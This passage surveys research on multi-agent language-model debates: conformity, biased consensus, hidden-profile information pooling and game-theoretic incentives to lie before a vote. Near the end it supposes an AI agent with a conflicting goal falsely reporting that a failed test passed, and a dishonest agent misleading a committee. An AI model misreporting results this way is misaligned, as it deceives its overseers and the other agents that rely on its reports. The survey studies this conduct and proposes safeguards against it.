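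Ni and Zou checked whether agents that switched to "Rome" still represented Spain, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into words that the model is poised to produce. Their score is the share of readings in which the original country or city was among the top 100 words or word fragments, minus the same share for an unrelated one. In a second version of the experiment, they hid the agent's first answer from it:

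| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Yielded, first answer hidden | Score if yielded, visible | Score if yielded, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In every model, agents that yielded still represented the original premise when their first answer was hidden, and in three of the models they clearly did so when it was visible too.

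Hiding the first answer matters at least as much for the design of debates. It made Qwen3.5-4B yield on 89% of questions instead of 8%. This supports the earlier suggestion that Jang's agents changed sides more often than Qian's because they had no reminder of their original positions. The support is partial, since Ni and Zou used factual questions and scripted peers, and Llama yielded less often when its first answer was hidden.

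Ni and Zou warn that a model can represent a premise without believing it. The model can work out "Spain" from the question alone, so the score may show only that the model took the usual first step before giving the majority's answer. Artificially strengthening the signal for the original country or city restored the first answer in up to 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when the strengthened signal was for an unrelated place. The effect was smaller in the larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama.

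A low score doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded either. When a prompt told agents to report a given answer whatever they believed, the original premise almost disappeared in three of the four models. The tests also cover only the 3 to 9% of the available facts that each model knew, and only peers who repeated one sentence word for word.

Reading agents' internal activity is not an easy way to make their vote more accurate. In debates without scripted peers, Ni and Zou took each agent's internally favoured answer as a hidden vote. In the first round of discussion, these hidden votes were slightly less accurate than the stated ones in all four models. They were more accurate only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, where many agents had inexplicably switched to answers that no peer had given.

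### How a small bias becomes a consensus

Some questions have no right answer to recover, but debate can still turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the share of agents choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 when it is unanimous. After each round, on average,

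new m = tanh((λzm + h)/T)

Here h is each agent's own bias, λ is how strongly it conforms, and z is the number of other agents whose answers it sees. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose h/T is 0.05, so an agent on its own chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time. Starting from an even split, a large group would settle as follows:

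| Conformity relative to randomness (λz/T) | Final share choosing the favoured option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| 2 | 98% |

The change happens around λz/T = 1. Below that point, random variation keeps breaking up the majority. Above it, a small lead attracts more agents than randomness removes, so the group settles on one option and stays there. The transition is more gradual in a small group, which may also settle on the other option if its first answers happen to lean that way.

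Okawa tested the model on choices between two meaningless symbols and between a woman and a man for certain jobs. At low temperatures, groups turned weak biases into near-unanimity within a few rounds. The same happened in more realistic tasks. Ten agents building share portfolios quickly settled on holdings concentrated in the United States, which earned poorer returns. Six judges running on GPT-3.5 came to favour replies that GPT-3.5 had written, and agreed less often with human judges.

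Mixing models weakened the effect. When all three agents ran on the same model, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the model and on the bias Okawa had added. In teams that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, m stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Different models tip at different levels of bias, and some lean in opposite directions, so a slight bias no longer moves them all together. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in the portfolio and judging tasks.

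This remedy depends on the models having different biases. The strong correlations between models' errors suggest that they often share misconceptions, and a mixed team can lock in to a shared misconception too. Conformity also varies between models. In the task about jobs, Okawa's estimate of λ was negative for the GPT models, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. In the two simple tasks, agents saw only a list of the others' choices, so those results are weak evidence about debates in which agents can read one another's reasons.

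### The shape of the network

In Okawa's model, an agent that sees fewer others is under less pressure, and the experiments confirmed that sparse connections weaken consensus. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about false beliefs. Agents in groups of 12 estimated the probability of various claims and revised their estimates over eight rounds. Some groups were fully connected, while others formed rings, stars or loosely linked clusters. Changing the network moved the final average belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82.

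Average belief drifted differently in each model. When two agents running on Qwen2.5-0.5B exchanged estimates, their average belief rose by about 0.23 for true claims and 0.25 for false ones, so they were agreeing with claims whether or not they were true. This drift accumulates regardless of the network's structure. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, agents using four of the eight models usually ended up believing false claims. The wording of messages also affected beliefs. With Qwen2.5-3B, the final average belief was 0.30 when agents wrote assertively and 0.61 when they hedged.

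But Dhayalkar's agents heard from one neighbour at a time, so none faced a majority. Mansuri's threshold appears only when agents see at least three others, and Okawa's experiments varied how many others an agent saw. The network may therefore matter more in the usual kind of debate than Dhayalkar's title implies. Dhayalkar also tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters.

Sparse networks can also make it harder to tell whether a debate has reached consensus. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) distinguishes panels in which neighbouring agents agree from panels that agree as a whole. A program that ends a debate once most agents agree with their neighbours could therefore stop too early.

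In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied agents that try to agree on one of two words when there is no right answer. They simulated large populations using response patterns taken from four language models. Sparse networks slowed agreement by a factor of up to twelve but rarely changed which word won.

The network had a larger effect on how easily a stubborn minority could overturn an established word. In the most uneven network, the minority typically needed 3% of the population if its members held the best-connected positions, 16% if their positions were random and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. But in Dhayalkar's simulations of factual beliefs, a stubborn 10% moved the average by no more than 0.15 and mainly prevented agreement. Agents choosing a word succeed only by matching one another, which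 probably makes them easier to sway than agents judging whether a claim is true.

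## Pooling evidence that only one agent holds

In most of the debates described so far, every agent had the same facts. Discussion can do more when each agent knows something the others don't, because a vote cannot combine facts that are split among the voters. The committee looking for a political moderate had this problem.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a simple example. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one arrived, and they must decide whether the two match. If both types are equally common, each agent should put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. No formula can extract the answer from two reports of 50%, but the agents can settle the question by naming the connectors.

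In a harder version, the product also had to meet other requirements, such as capacity and temperature. When the agents reported only probabilities, a standard formula for combining them gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A model got all 60 right when a program gave it the specifications themselves.

Sometimes agents need to share only their probabilities. If three agents each read a separate sensor, and the sensors err independently, the same formula gives exactly the probability that someone who saw all three readings would reach. Agents need to share the facts themselves when the significance of one fact depends on another.

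### The hidden-profile design

In 1985 the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden profile, a task that tests whether groups pool facts that only one member holds. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private facts, as in the job-candidate task that Mansuri and colleagues used. The members don't know which of their facts are private.

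Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, use the example of four village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each leader knows one further fact:

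| Leader | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

Leaders 1 and 2 can together work out that the bridge will soon flood, and leaders 3 and 4 can together work out that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by car. But no leader's own information gives them much reason to choose it, so a vote before the discussion will almost certainly pick one of the two towns.

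Even a sincere discussion favours the shared facts. Suppose each leader mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, but a private fact will come up only 30% of the time. The group will hear all four private facts less than 1% of the time.

Human groups show this bias. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talk much more about shared facts than private ones, and solve hidden profiles less often than problems on which everyone has all the facts. Li and colleagues ran three hidden-profile tasks with groups of four people. The share of participants who chose correctly rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% among those who had received every fact at the start.

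### Scores on HiddenBench

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and selected 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when each had only its own facts and they could not discuss them.

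Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. How well a model solved the tasks alone poorly predicted how well a group would do. After discussion, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than it did alone with all the facts.

Some models released in 2026 have the same problem. The table adds results from Babu and colleagues and from Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*:

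| Model | After open discussion | With all the facts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 98% | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38% | 91% | Babu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 95% | Babu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25% | 90% | Imel and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Li and colleagues counted individual agents' answers, while the other two teams counted group votes. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents also talked for only two rounds.

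HiddenBench may also understate how well discussion can work, because its standard prompt includes an instruction to keep each message to one or two sentences. In *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), teams running on GPT-5.5 succeeded on two sets of legal tasks 55% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 79% when the limit was 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain.

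Park and colleagues made their tasks from real contracts, company filings, medical records and papers, and software. For each task, they identified a set of facts that settles the answer only when all of them are present. Across eight models, the average success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when a program divided these facts among a team than when one model received them all. It fell another 19.9 points when each member had to find its fact in a longer document. The problem therefore also occurs outside invented puzzles with misleading shared facts.

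### Where the facts get lost

A private fact may have no effect because the agent holding it doesn't mention it, because the others give it too little weight, or because the group has already settled on an answer. On HiddenBench, the main problem is that agents don't mention their private facts. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made agents disclose everything they knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could evidently use the facts once these were shared.

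Imel and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, though the program that checked for matching text may have missed paraphrases. Another test also suggests that the agents failed to share useful evidence. A model that read the whole discussion chose correctly 26% of the time, compared with 36% for one that received no notes. The agents had mostly shared the misleading facts. Mansuri and colleagues also report that reasoning models disclose the clues that support their own answer and withhold contrary ones.

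An agent may also be unable to tell which of its facts matter. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual with up to 64 entries, and strictly limited the length of their messages. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other could send the relevant entry, and the pair succeeded in all 100 cases. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the pair succeeded in 74. But a request can be too narrow. In Park's finance tasks, a coordinator often asked for only part of what a well-informed member knew, and broader requests drew out more.

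Facts that agents do mention can still receive too little weight. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decisions with 12 facts each, such as a hospital's choice of scanner supplier. Five facts favoured the right supplier, three favoured its main rival and four were irrelevant. A model read all 12, each labelled with the agents who had stated it. When the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, the three models tested chose correctly 54 to 73% of the time. Removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 97%.

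The models had apparently treated a fact from four agents as stronger evidence than a fact from one. That would be sensible if the four had observed it independently, but the researchers had given it to all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this kind of overcounting, which persisted here even though every fact was in the text.

Messages from members who know nothing useful can also hurt a team's performance. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave long source documents to team members who held none of the necessary facts. The team's success rate was 21% when the final decision-maker read everyone's messages, and 69% when it read only messages from members who held the facts.

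The effect of early agreement is harder to separate from that of silence. Li and colleagues noticed that agents in weaker groups quickly endorsed a popular option before the private facts were shared. With GPT-4.1, extending the discussion from 15 to 20 rounds lowered accuracy from 23% to 13%. Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23% to 49%, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. These experiments used only three tasks, so the exact figures mean little. Since groups did very well when all agents disclosed all their information at the start, early agreement probably does harm mainly by ending the search for facts, rather than by making agents reject facts they have heard.

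### Facts that disappear as agents agree

Agents can also stop mentioning facts that they stated at the beginning. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, followed individual facts through discussions of moral disputes from Reddit and public issues in the news. They split the background to each question into short, checkable facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. After each of three rounds, a judge model recorded the facts and position in every agent's latest message. Wan and colleagues used three measures:

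- System retention compares the facts that the group started with and the facts that still appear in at least one agent's message.
- Agent retention makes the same comparison between each agent's own initial facts and its own message, then averages over the agents.
- Stance entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents taking each position. It is highest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous.

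Both retention scores divide the number of facts that two lists have in common by the number that appear on either list. When every agent could read every other agent's messages, system retention of critical facts after three rounds was:

| Model | Moral disputes | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts on news issues in a full discussion, and over 72% with sparser networks. Stance entropy fell in every round of their discussions, so the agents agreed more while citing less of the evidence. A control suggests that interaction causes most of the loss. Agents that wrote three rounds about the news without reading one another's messages lost only 19.2% of the critical facts.

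The agent-level figures, which show even larger losses of 60 to 85%, are misleading. Suppose an agent starts with five facts, repeats all five and adds five that it has learnt from others. Its lists before and after share five facts out of ten, so its score falls from 1 to 0.5, although it has done exactly what pooling requires.

System retention doesn't have this fault, but it covers only the latest messages. An agent might leave out a fact because someone has already stated it, and still take it into account. Wan and colleagues therefore looked for effects on judgment. On moral cases that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly, the group's final judgment was wrong 19.2% of the time. This suggests that losing facts harms judgment, but the initial positions assigned to the agents could have caused some of the errors even if no facts had been lost.

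Preventing agreement does not preserve the facts. Agents prompted to be stubborn kept more varied positions but lost about as many facts as the others. There is also little sign that mixing models helps. A team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts on news issues, more than GPT-4.1 alone but less than either of the other two alone.

### Asking for the missing evidence

Babu and colleagues designed Consilience to draw out private facts without telling the program what they are. It replaces a fixed speaking order with the following steps:

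1. Every agent reports how probable it thinks each option is.
2. The program measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated what others had said. It also checks for premature consensus, which means high early confidence with little new evidence.
3. It chooses one of four requests: challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or hear from someone who has said little.
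4. It compares the likely effect of that request with the alternatives by having agents write trial replies. If the request does too badly, the program replaces it.
5. For a challenge or an explanation, it calls on the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. For the other two requests, it calls on the agent who has spoken least.

The cycle then repeats until the agents vote. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for step 4, but it concerns the program's own score for the discussion and doesn't imply that the final answer is correct.

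On HiddenBench, the best version averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 43% to 100%. The 83% average was 13 points higher than when every agent had all the facts but did not discuss them.

This last comparison is doubtful. Consilience's scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the other scores fit three runs of all 65 tasks, so the two sets of results probably cover different tasks. If Consilience had failed on all 20 missing tasks, its average would be 57%, still more than double the score for taking turns but lower than the 70% for agents with all the facts.

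Much of the gain may come from asking agents for facts. Babu and colleagues removed one request at a time and found that accuracy fell most when they removed the request to hear from quiet agents. Li and colleagues also got large gains from a much simpler procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks and models, but the simpler one needs no trial replies, which makes it a natural first choice.

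Training can also improve teamwork. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on financial questions and rewarded only the quality of the team's final answer. On new questions for teams of four, the average score rose from 26% to 41%, and all four members spoke in 83% of discussions, up from 63%. But the share of necessary facts that reached the discussion did not clearly change, so the trained agents may have become better at finishing the task without becoming better at sharing evidence.

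## Strategic reporting of information before a vote

In the experiments on hidden profiles, agents with a common goal failed to mention useful facts. Committee members who want different decisions may also misreport what they know on purpose. Economists study this with a game in three stages:

1. Each member privately receives a signal, which is a piece of evidence about the facts.
2. Each member may send the others a message. Messages are free and nobody can check them, so economists call them cheap talk.
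3. Everyone votes.

Members care only about the decision, so they will lie whenever a lie gets them a decision they prefer. The main question is whether honest reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by changing only their own behaviour.

### Votes that matter only when they are decisive

A vote affects the result only when it is pivotal, meaning that the other votes do not already settle the outcome. A strategic voter therefore asks what would have to be true for her vote to be pivotal.

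Suppose 12 jurors must be unanimous to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror's signal is right 80% of the time. One juror's signal points to innocence. If the others vote according to their signals, her vote matters only when all 11 of their signals point to guilt. Her signal cancels one of theirs, and the remaining ten put the odds of guilt at 4¹⁰ to 1, or more than a million to one, so she should vote to convict despite her own evidence.

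If every juror reasons this way, a vote to convict no longer shows what a juror saw. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the consequences in 1998. In their equilibrium, jurors who see a sign of innocence still vote to convict some of the time. In the example, if jurors consider both kinds of error equally bad, they do so 81% of the time. The error rates are then:

| Rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
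|---|---|---|
| All 12 votes needed to convict | 14% | 37% |
| 7 of 12 votes needed to convict | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Under the seven-vote rule, jurors can vote according to their signals because none would gain by doing otherwise. Requiring unanimity here makes jurors more likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, even though the rule is meant to protect the innocent.

In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen cautions that this is an abstract model, not a claim about how people reason. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that under unanimity many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well. The 1998 model also leaves out discussion.

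### Why a juror might lie

Discussion lets jurors vote on the full evidence if they all report their signals, but it can fail, as an example in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows. Three jurors have one signal each. Two are cautious and want to convict only if all three signals point to guilt. The third, the severe juror, wants to convict if at least one does. All three know which of them is severe, and a conviction must be unanimous. Before voting, the jurors hold a straw poll in which each is supposed to report their signal.

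Suppose the severe juror has seen a sign of innocence, and expects the cautious jurors to report honestly and to believe her:

| Signs of guilt seen by the cautious jurors | Verdict if she tells the truth | Verdict if she reports guilt | Verdict she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | acquittal | conviction | conviction |
| 1 | acquittal | acquittal | conviction |
| 0 | acquittal | acquittal | acquittal |

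Her report changes the verdict only when both cautious jurors have seen signs of guilt, and in that case lying gets her the verdict she wants. The two cautious jurors form a majority, so the table stays the same under majority rule and she still has a reason to lie.

The cautious jurors can work this out too, so they will ignore her report and rely on their own two signals. If signals are right 80% of the time and both of theirs point to guilt, hers will too in 76% of cases. Cautious jurors who dislike both kinds of mistake equally will therefore convict. In the other 24%, they convict someone they would have acquitted if they had known her signal.

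The severe juror would have no reason to lie if she also needed three signs of guilt, because a lie could never get her a verdict she preferred. The jurors' standards don't have to be identical. With equal prior odds and signals that are right 80% of the time, guilt is 98% likely after three signs of guilt, and 80% likely after two signs of guilt and one of innocence. A juror who requires 85% certainty and one who requires 95% both need three signs of guilt, so they never disagree once they have all the evidence. A juror who requires only 75% would convict on two, and has the same reason to lie as the severe juror.

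*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) proves a general version of this result for juries that hold a straw poll and see the totals before they vote. If the jurors would always agree on the verdict given all the evidence, honest reporting is an equilibrium under every voting rule. If they know that their preferences differ, no voting rule guarantees that all of them will be honest. The working-paper version (Coughlan 1997) also identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly once they can talk or a mistrial is possible. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule, the opposite of the 1998 finding.

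### When jurors don't know what the others want

Uncertainty about the other jurors' standards can make honesty worthwhile. Austen-Smith and Feddersen suppose that each juror is cautious with probability q and severe otherwise, and knows only their own type. Under majority rule, a severe juror who has seen a sign of innocence can now change the verdict in two situations:

- Both of the others are cautious and have seen signs of guilt. A lie gets her the conviction she wants.
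- Both of the others are severe and have seen signs of innocence. A lie makes them convict someone against whom there is no evidence at all, which even a severe juror doesn't want.

If p is the probability that a signal is right, she does best to tell the truth when

(1 − q)² × [p³ + (1 − p)³] ≥ q² × p(1 − p)

The left side is the probability that her lie would backfire, and the right side is the probability that it would work. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, these are 0.13 and 0.04, so she tells the truth. The same reasoning applies in reverse to cautious jurors who have seen signs of guilt. All three jurors are honest if q is between about 0.36 and 0.64, and this range widens as the signals become more reliable.

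Outside that range, jurors of the rarer type have reason to lie because the others probably have different standards. *Deliberative democracy or market democracy* (Meirowitz, 2005) finds the same problem across a large set of possible institutions, where participants who expect to be in the minority have an incentive to misrepresent their information.

Unanimity removes the risk that keeps the severe juror honest. If her lie persuades two other severe jurors to convict someone against whom there is no evidence, she can still block the conviction by voting to acquit. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that, under unanimity, fully honest discussion is an equilibrium only if the members are certain to agree whenever they have all the evidence. When that condition holds, fully honest discussion is also an equilibrium under every other threshold.

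The theorem applies to two options and one round of simultaneous messages. It assumes that every combination of preferences and signals is possible, that some evidence would convince everyone, and that no member has already made up their mind. It also assumes that members agree on which option each piece of evidence supports. People often disagree about that, but the assumption makes honest sharing easier, so it strengthens the negative result.

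A rule that asks members to declare their biases before a discussion may make them less honest, because it removes the uncertainty about one another's biases that discourages lying.

The assumption that nobody can check the messages matters more. If jurors can show one another their evidence but can't forge it, the severe juror can't invent a sign of guilt, and her silence will suggest that she hasn't seen one. A unanimity rule may then encourage jurors to share more evidence than other voting rules would.

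### Why most voting rules allow the same outcomes

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allow any form of discussion before the vote, including several rounds and both private and public messages. They prove that all voting thresholds short of unanimity allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

If a jury of 12 can reach an outcome when seven votes are needed to convict, it can also reach that outcome when nine are needed. The jurors use the discussion to settle on the verdict that the seven-vote rule would have produced, and then they all vote for it. No single juror can change a result that everyone else supports, so nobody gains by voting differently. The incentive to lie during the discussion is also the same under both rules, because it depends only on how the group turns reports into a verdict. Under unanimity, one juror can block a conviction, so fewer outcomes are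 possible.

Without discussion, the threshold matters. In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, a four-person jury convicts whenever at least two of the first three jurors see signs of guilt. This outcome is an equilibrium if two votes are enough to convict. If three are needed, the fourth juror would have to vote to convict regardless of the evidence, and he requires too much proof to do that.

The result extends to more than two options and covers most familiar voting methods, including counting first choices and picking the option that beats every other. But it only describes which outcomes are possible, and these include the ones that arise when everyone ignores the discussion, so a group that talks could still do no better than one that doesn't.

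### Honest discussion and meta-agreement

Meta-agreement is not enough to make a discussion honest. The three jurors already have the shared dimension that Miller, and later Dryzek and List, hoped discussion would provide to protect voting. They agree that the issue is the strength of the evidence and differ only in how much they require. No cycle is possible, because there are only two verdicts, but the severe juror still has a reason to lie. Coughlan's condition, that jurors would always agree once they had the evidence, is much closer to the substantive agreement that meta-agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

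Discussion can prevent majority cycles even when some participants are dishonest, because a dishonest discussion can still make rankings single-peaked. Suppose a councillor who wants a 20 mph limit exaggerates the number of accidents at higher speeds. Colleagues who believe him may all have single-peaked rankings, but the median member may favour a lower limit than the facts justify.

In *Game Theory, Information, and Deliberative Democracy*, Landa and Meirowitz (2009) argue that game theory, with a suitably broad notion of rationality and a diverse set of motives, is particularly well suited to studying how institutions affect deliberation. They are replying to critics who doubt its relevance. One could also object that deliberation is supposed to be an exchange of reasons in good faith, not a game between schemers. But the severe juror supports their case, because she has a reason to mislead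 the others even though she has no personal stake in the verdict and may sincerely believe that her standard of proof is the just one. Results like Coughlan's can therefore help deliberative theorists choose better procedures, as well as warning them about bad ones.

### How honest people are in experiments

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups whose members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and made decisions more efficient throughout. Participants' messages were public and consistently revealed their private information. In theory, the rules can produce similar results after discussion, but people with conflicting interests need not be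 this honest.

Participants in other experiments shared less. Gerardi and Yariv report that participants in Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment tended to reveal their information before voting, but not as fully as Coughlan's theory predicts. Myers (2009) also found, in *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation*, that sharing was rarely perfect. So people seem to respond less sharply to incentives than the theory assumes, sometimes revealing more than it predicts and sometimes less.

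Some members may report their information honestly because they don't notice that lying would benefit them. In *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, Le Quement and Marcin (2020) investigated whether concern for others or limits on strategic thinking affect what members report. Their results fit a model in which people differ in strategic sophistication. If that model is right, more sophisticated members might be less honest.

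### A poll before the vote

*The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple form of discussion in which members take a non-binding poll, see the totals and then vote. Some members always want to accept a proposal, some always want to reject it, and the rest want whichever option suits the facts. Neither group with fixed views is a majority.

Han and colleagues study equilibria in which no group of members could gain much by changing their strategies together. They prove that, as the number of members grows, every such equilibrium becomes almost certain to select the option most members would want if they knew the facts. In one of these equilibria, open-minded members report their signals in the poll and then vote for whichever option looks better given the totals.

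This does not contradict Coughlan. In a large group, the combined signals make the answer nearly certain, so open-minded members with different standards of proof will almost always agree. They also know how many members have fixed views and can allow for those members when reading the totals. A panel of three has too few signals to reach that near certainty.

Han and colleagues also ran votes in which 40 language-model agents decided whether to hire a candidate. They instructed five agents to favour hiring in any case, three to oppose it in any case, and 32 to hire only a qualified candidate. Each agent received a private impression of the candidate, good or bad. In the harder condition, a qualified candidate made a good impression 80% of the time and an unqualified one 60%. An unqualified candidate would therefore impress about 19 of the 32 agents seeking a qualified candidate, who would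 form a majority with the five supporters. If those 32 agents report their impressions honestly, hiring is justified only if it receives at least 28 votes in the poll.

| Correct decisions | Single vote | Poll, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, given exact probabilities | 56% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1, given a verbal description | 52% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, given exact probabilities | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, given a verbal description | 52% | 50% |

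In this set-up, open-minded agents who voted on their impressions alone would be right about 55% of the time, and agents who interpreted an honest poll perfectly would be right about 90%. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, came close to the 90% limit when it had the exact probabilities. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gained nothing from the poll. Each figure comes from only 50 votes. In an easier condition, where impressions were right 80% of the time for both kinds of candidate, both models always made the correct decision, with or without a poll.

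The experiment mainly tests whether agents can use shared information. It provides little evidence about honesty, because the 32 open-minded agents had the same goal and no reason to mislead one another.

### Where model agents get their preferences

An agent's standard of proof comes from its training and prompt, not from personal values as a juror's does. In an ordinary debate, every agent has the same instruction to find the right answer, so Coughlan's condition roughly holds and no agent gains by lying.

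A designer can create a conflict by giving agents different goals. Suppose three agents must agree before a company releases a program. Two have instructions to avoid releasing bugs, and the third to avoid delays. The third agent is in the severe juror's position, and could get its way by reporting that a failed test had passed. Agents that negotiate for different people or companies would have such conflicts from the start.

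The theory suggests some precautions. A program can send the test results directly to all three agents, so that none has to trust another's report. It can also hide the agents' goals from one another, although this may not help if one goal is much more common than the other, and it won't secure full honesty under unanimity. Designers should be especially careful about requiring unanimity, as some debate procedures do. These precautions matter only if models respond to incentives to lie. An agent may not notice that a lie would help it, or its training may prevent it from lying.

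Experiments show that cheap talk (non-binding messages) can change models' behaviour, but the games studied had no private signals and no vote. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports 19,200 ten-round matches between pairs of agents, using four small models. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, to a game in which the players' interests coincide. In half the matches, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every move.

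Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also earned more and chose the cooperative move more often, by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game. Much of the average effect comes from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which changed moves more than 90% of the time without messages, usually alternating in every round. The rate fell by only 14.5 points for Gemma 2 and 8.3 for Falcon 3.

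*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, also found that messages made cooperation rates steadier in most of the cases tested. The prompts told agents to interpret the other player's statements cautiously. Classical theory predicts that players with opposed interests will exchange meaningless messages, so these models seem more responsive to cheap talk than the theory predicts. This responsiveness could help a committee of honest agents, but it could also make it easy for one dishonest agent to mislead a committee.

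These messages are about what an agent intends to do, whereas the severe juror lies about what she has seen. The three-juror example would test this kind of lying more directly. A researcher could give each agent a standard of proof and a private signal, then count false reports under majority rule and unanimity, with the standards either public or hidden. If models behave as the theory predicts, hiding the standards should make the severe agent more honest under majority rule but not under unanimity.

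## Delphi and nominal group procedures

In an open debate, every agent reads every other agent's answer, which can lead agents to conform and reach consensus too early. Human committees have similar problems, and researchers designed two procedures to let members share what they know with less pressure to agree. The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique in the late 1960s.

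### How the procedures work

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three problems with face-to-face discussion. Dominant people sway the group, although how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the talk serves the members' own interests instead of the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform. A Delphi study tries to avoid these problems as follows:

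1. Each member answers a questionnaire alone, usually with a numerical estimate and reasons. Nobody can follow the first speaker, because there isn't one.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers without names. Members can't defer to a senior colleague, and the facilitator can leave out irrelevant remarks.
3. Members revise their answers privately. They can change their minds without losing face, or keep their views without openly defying the majority.
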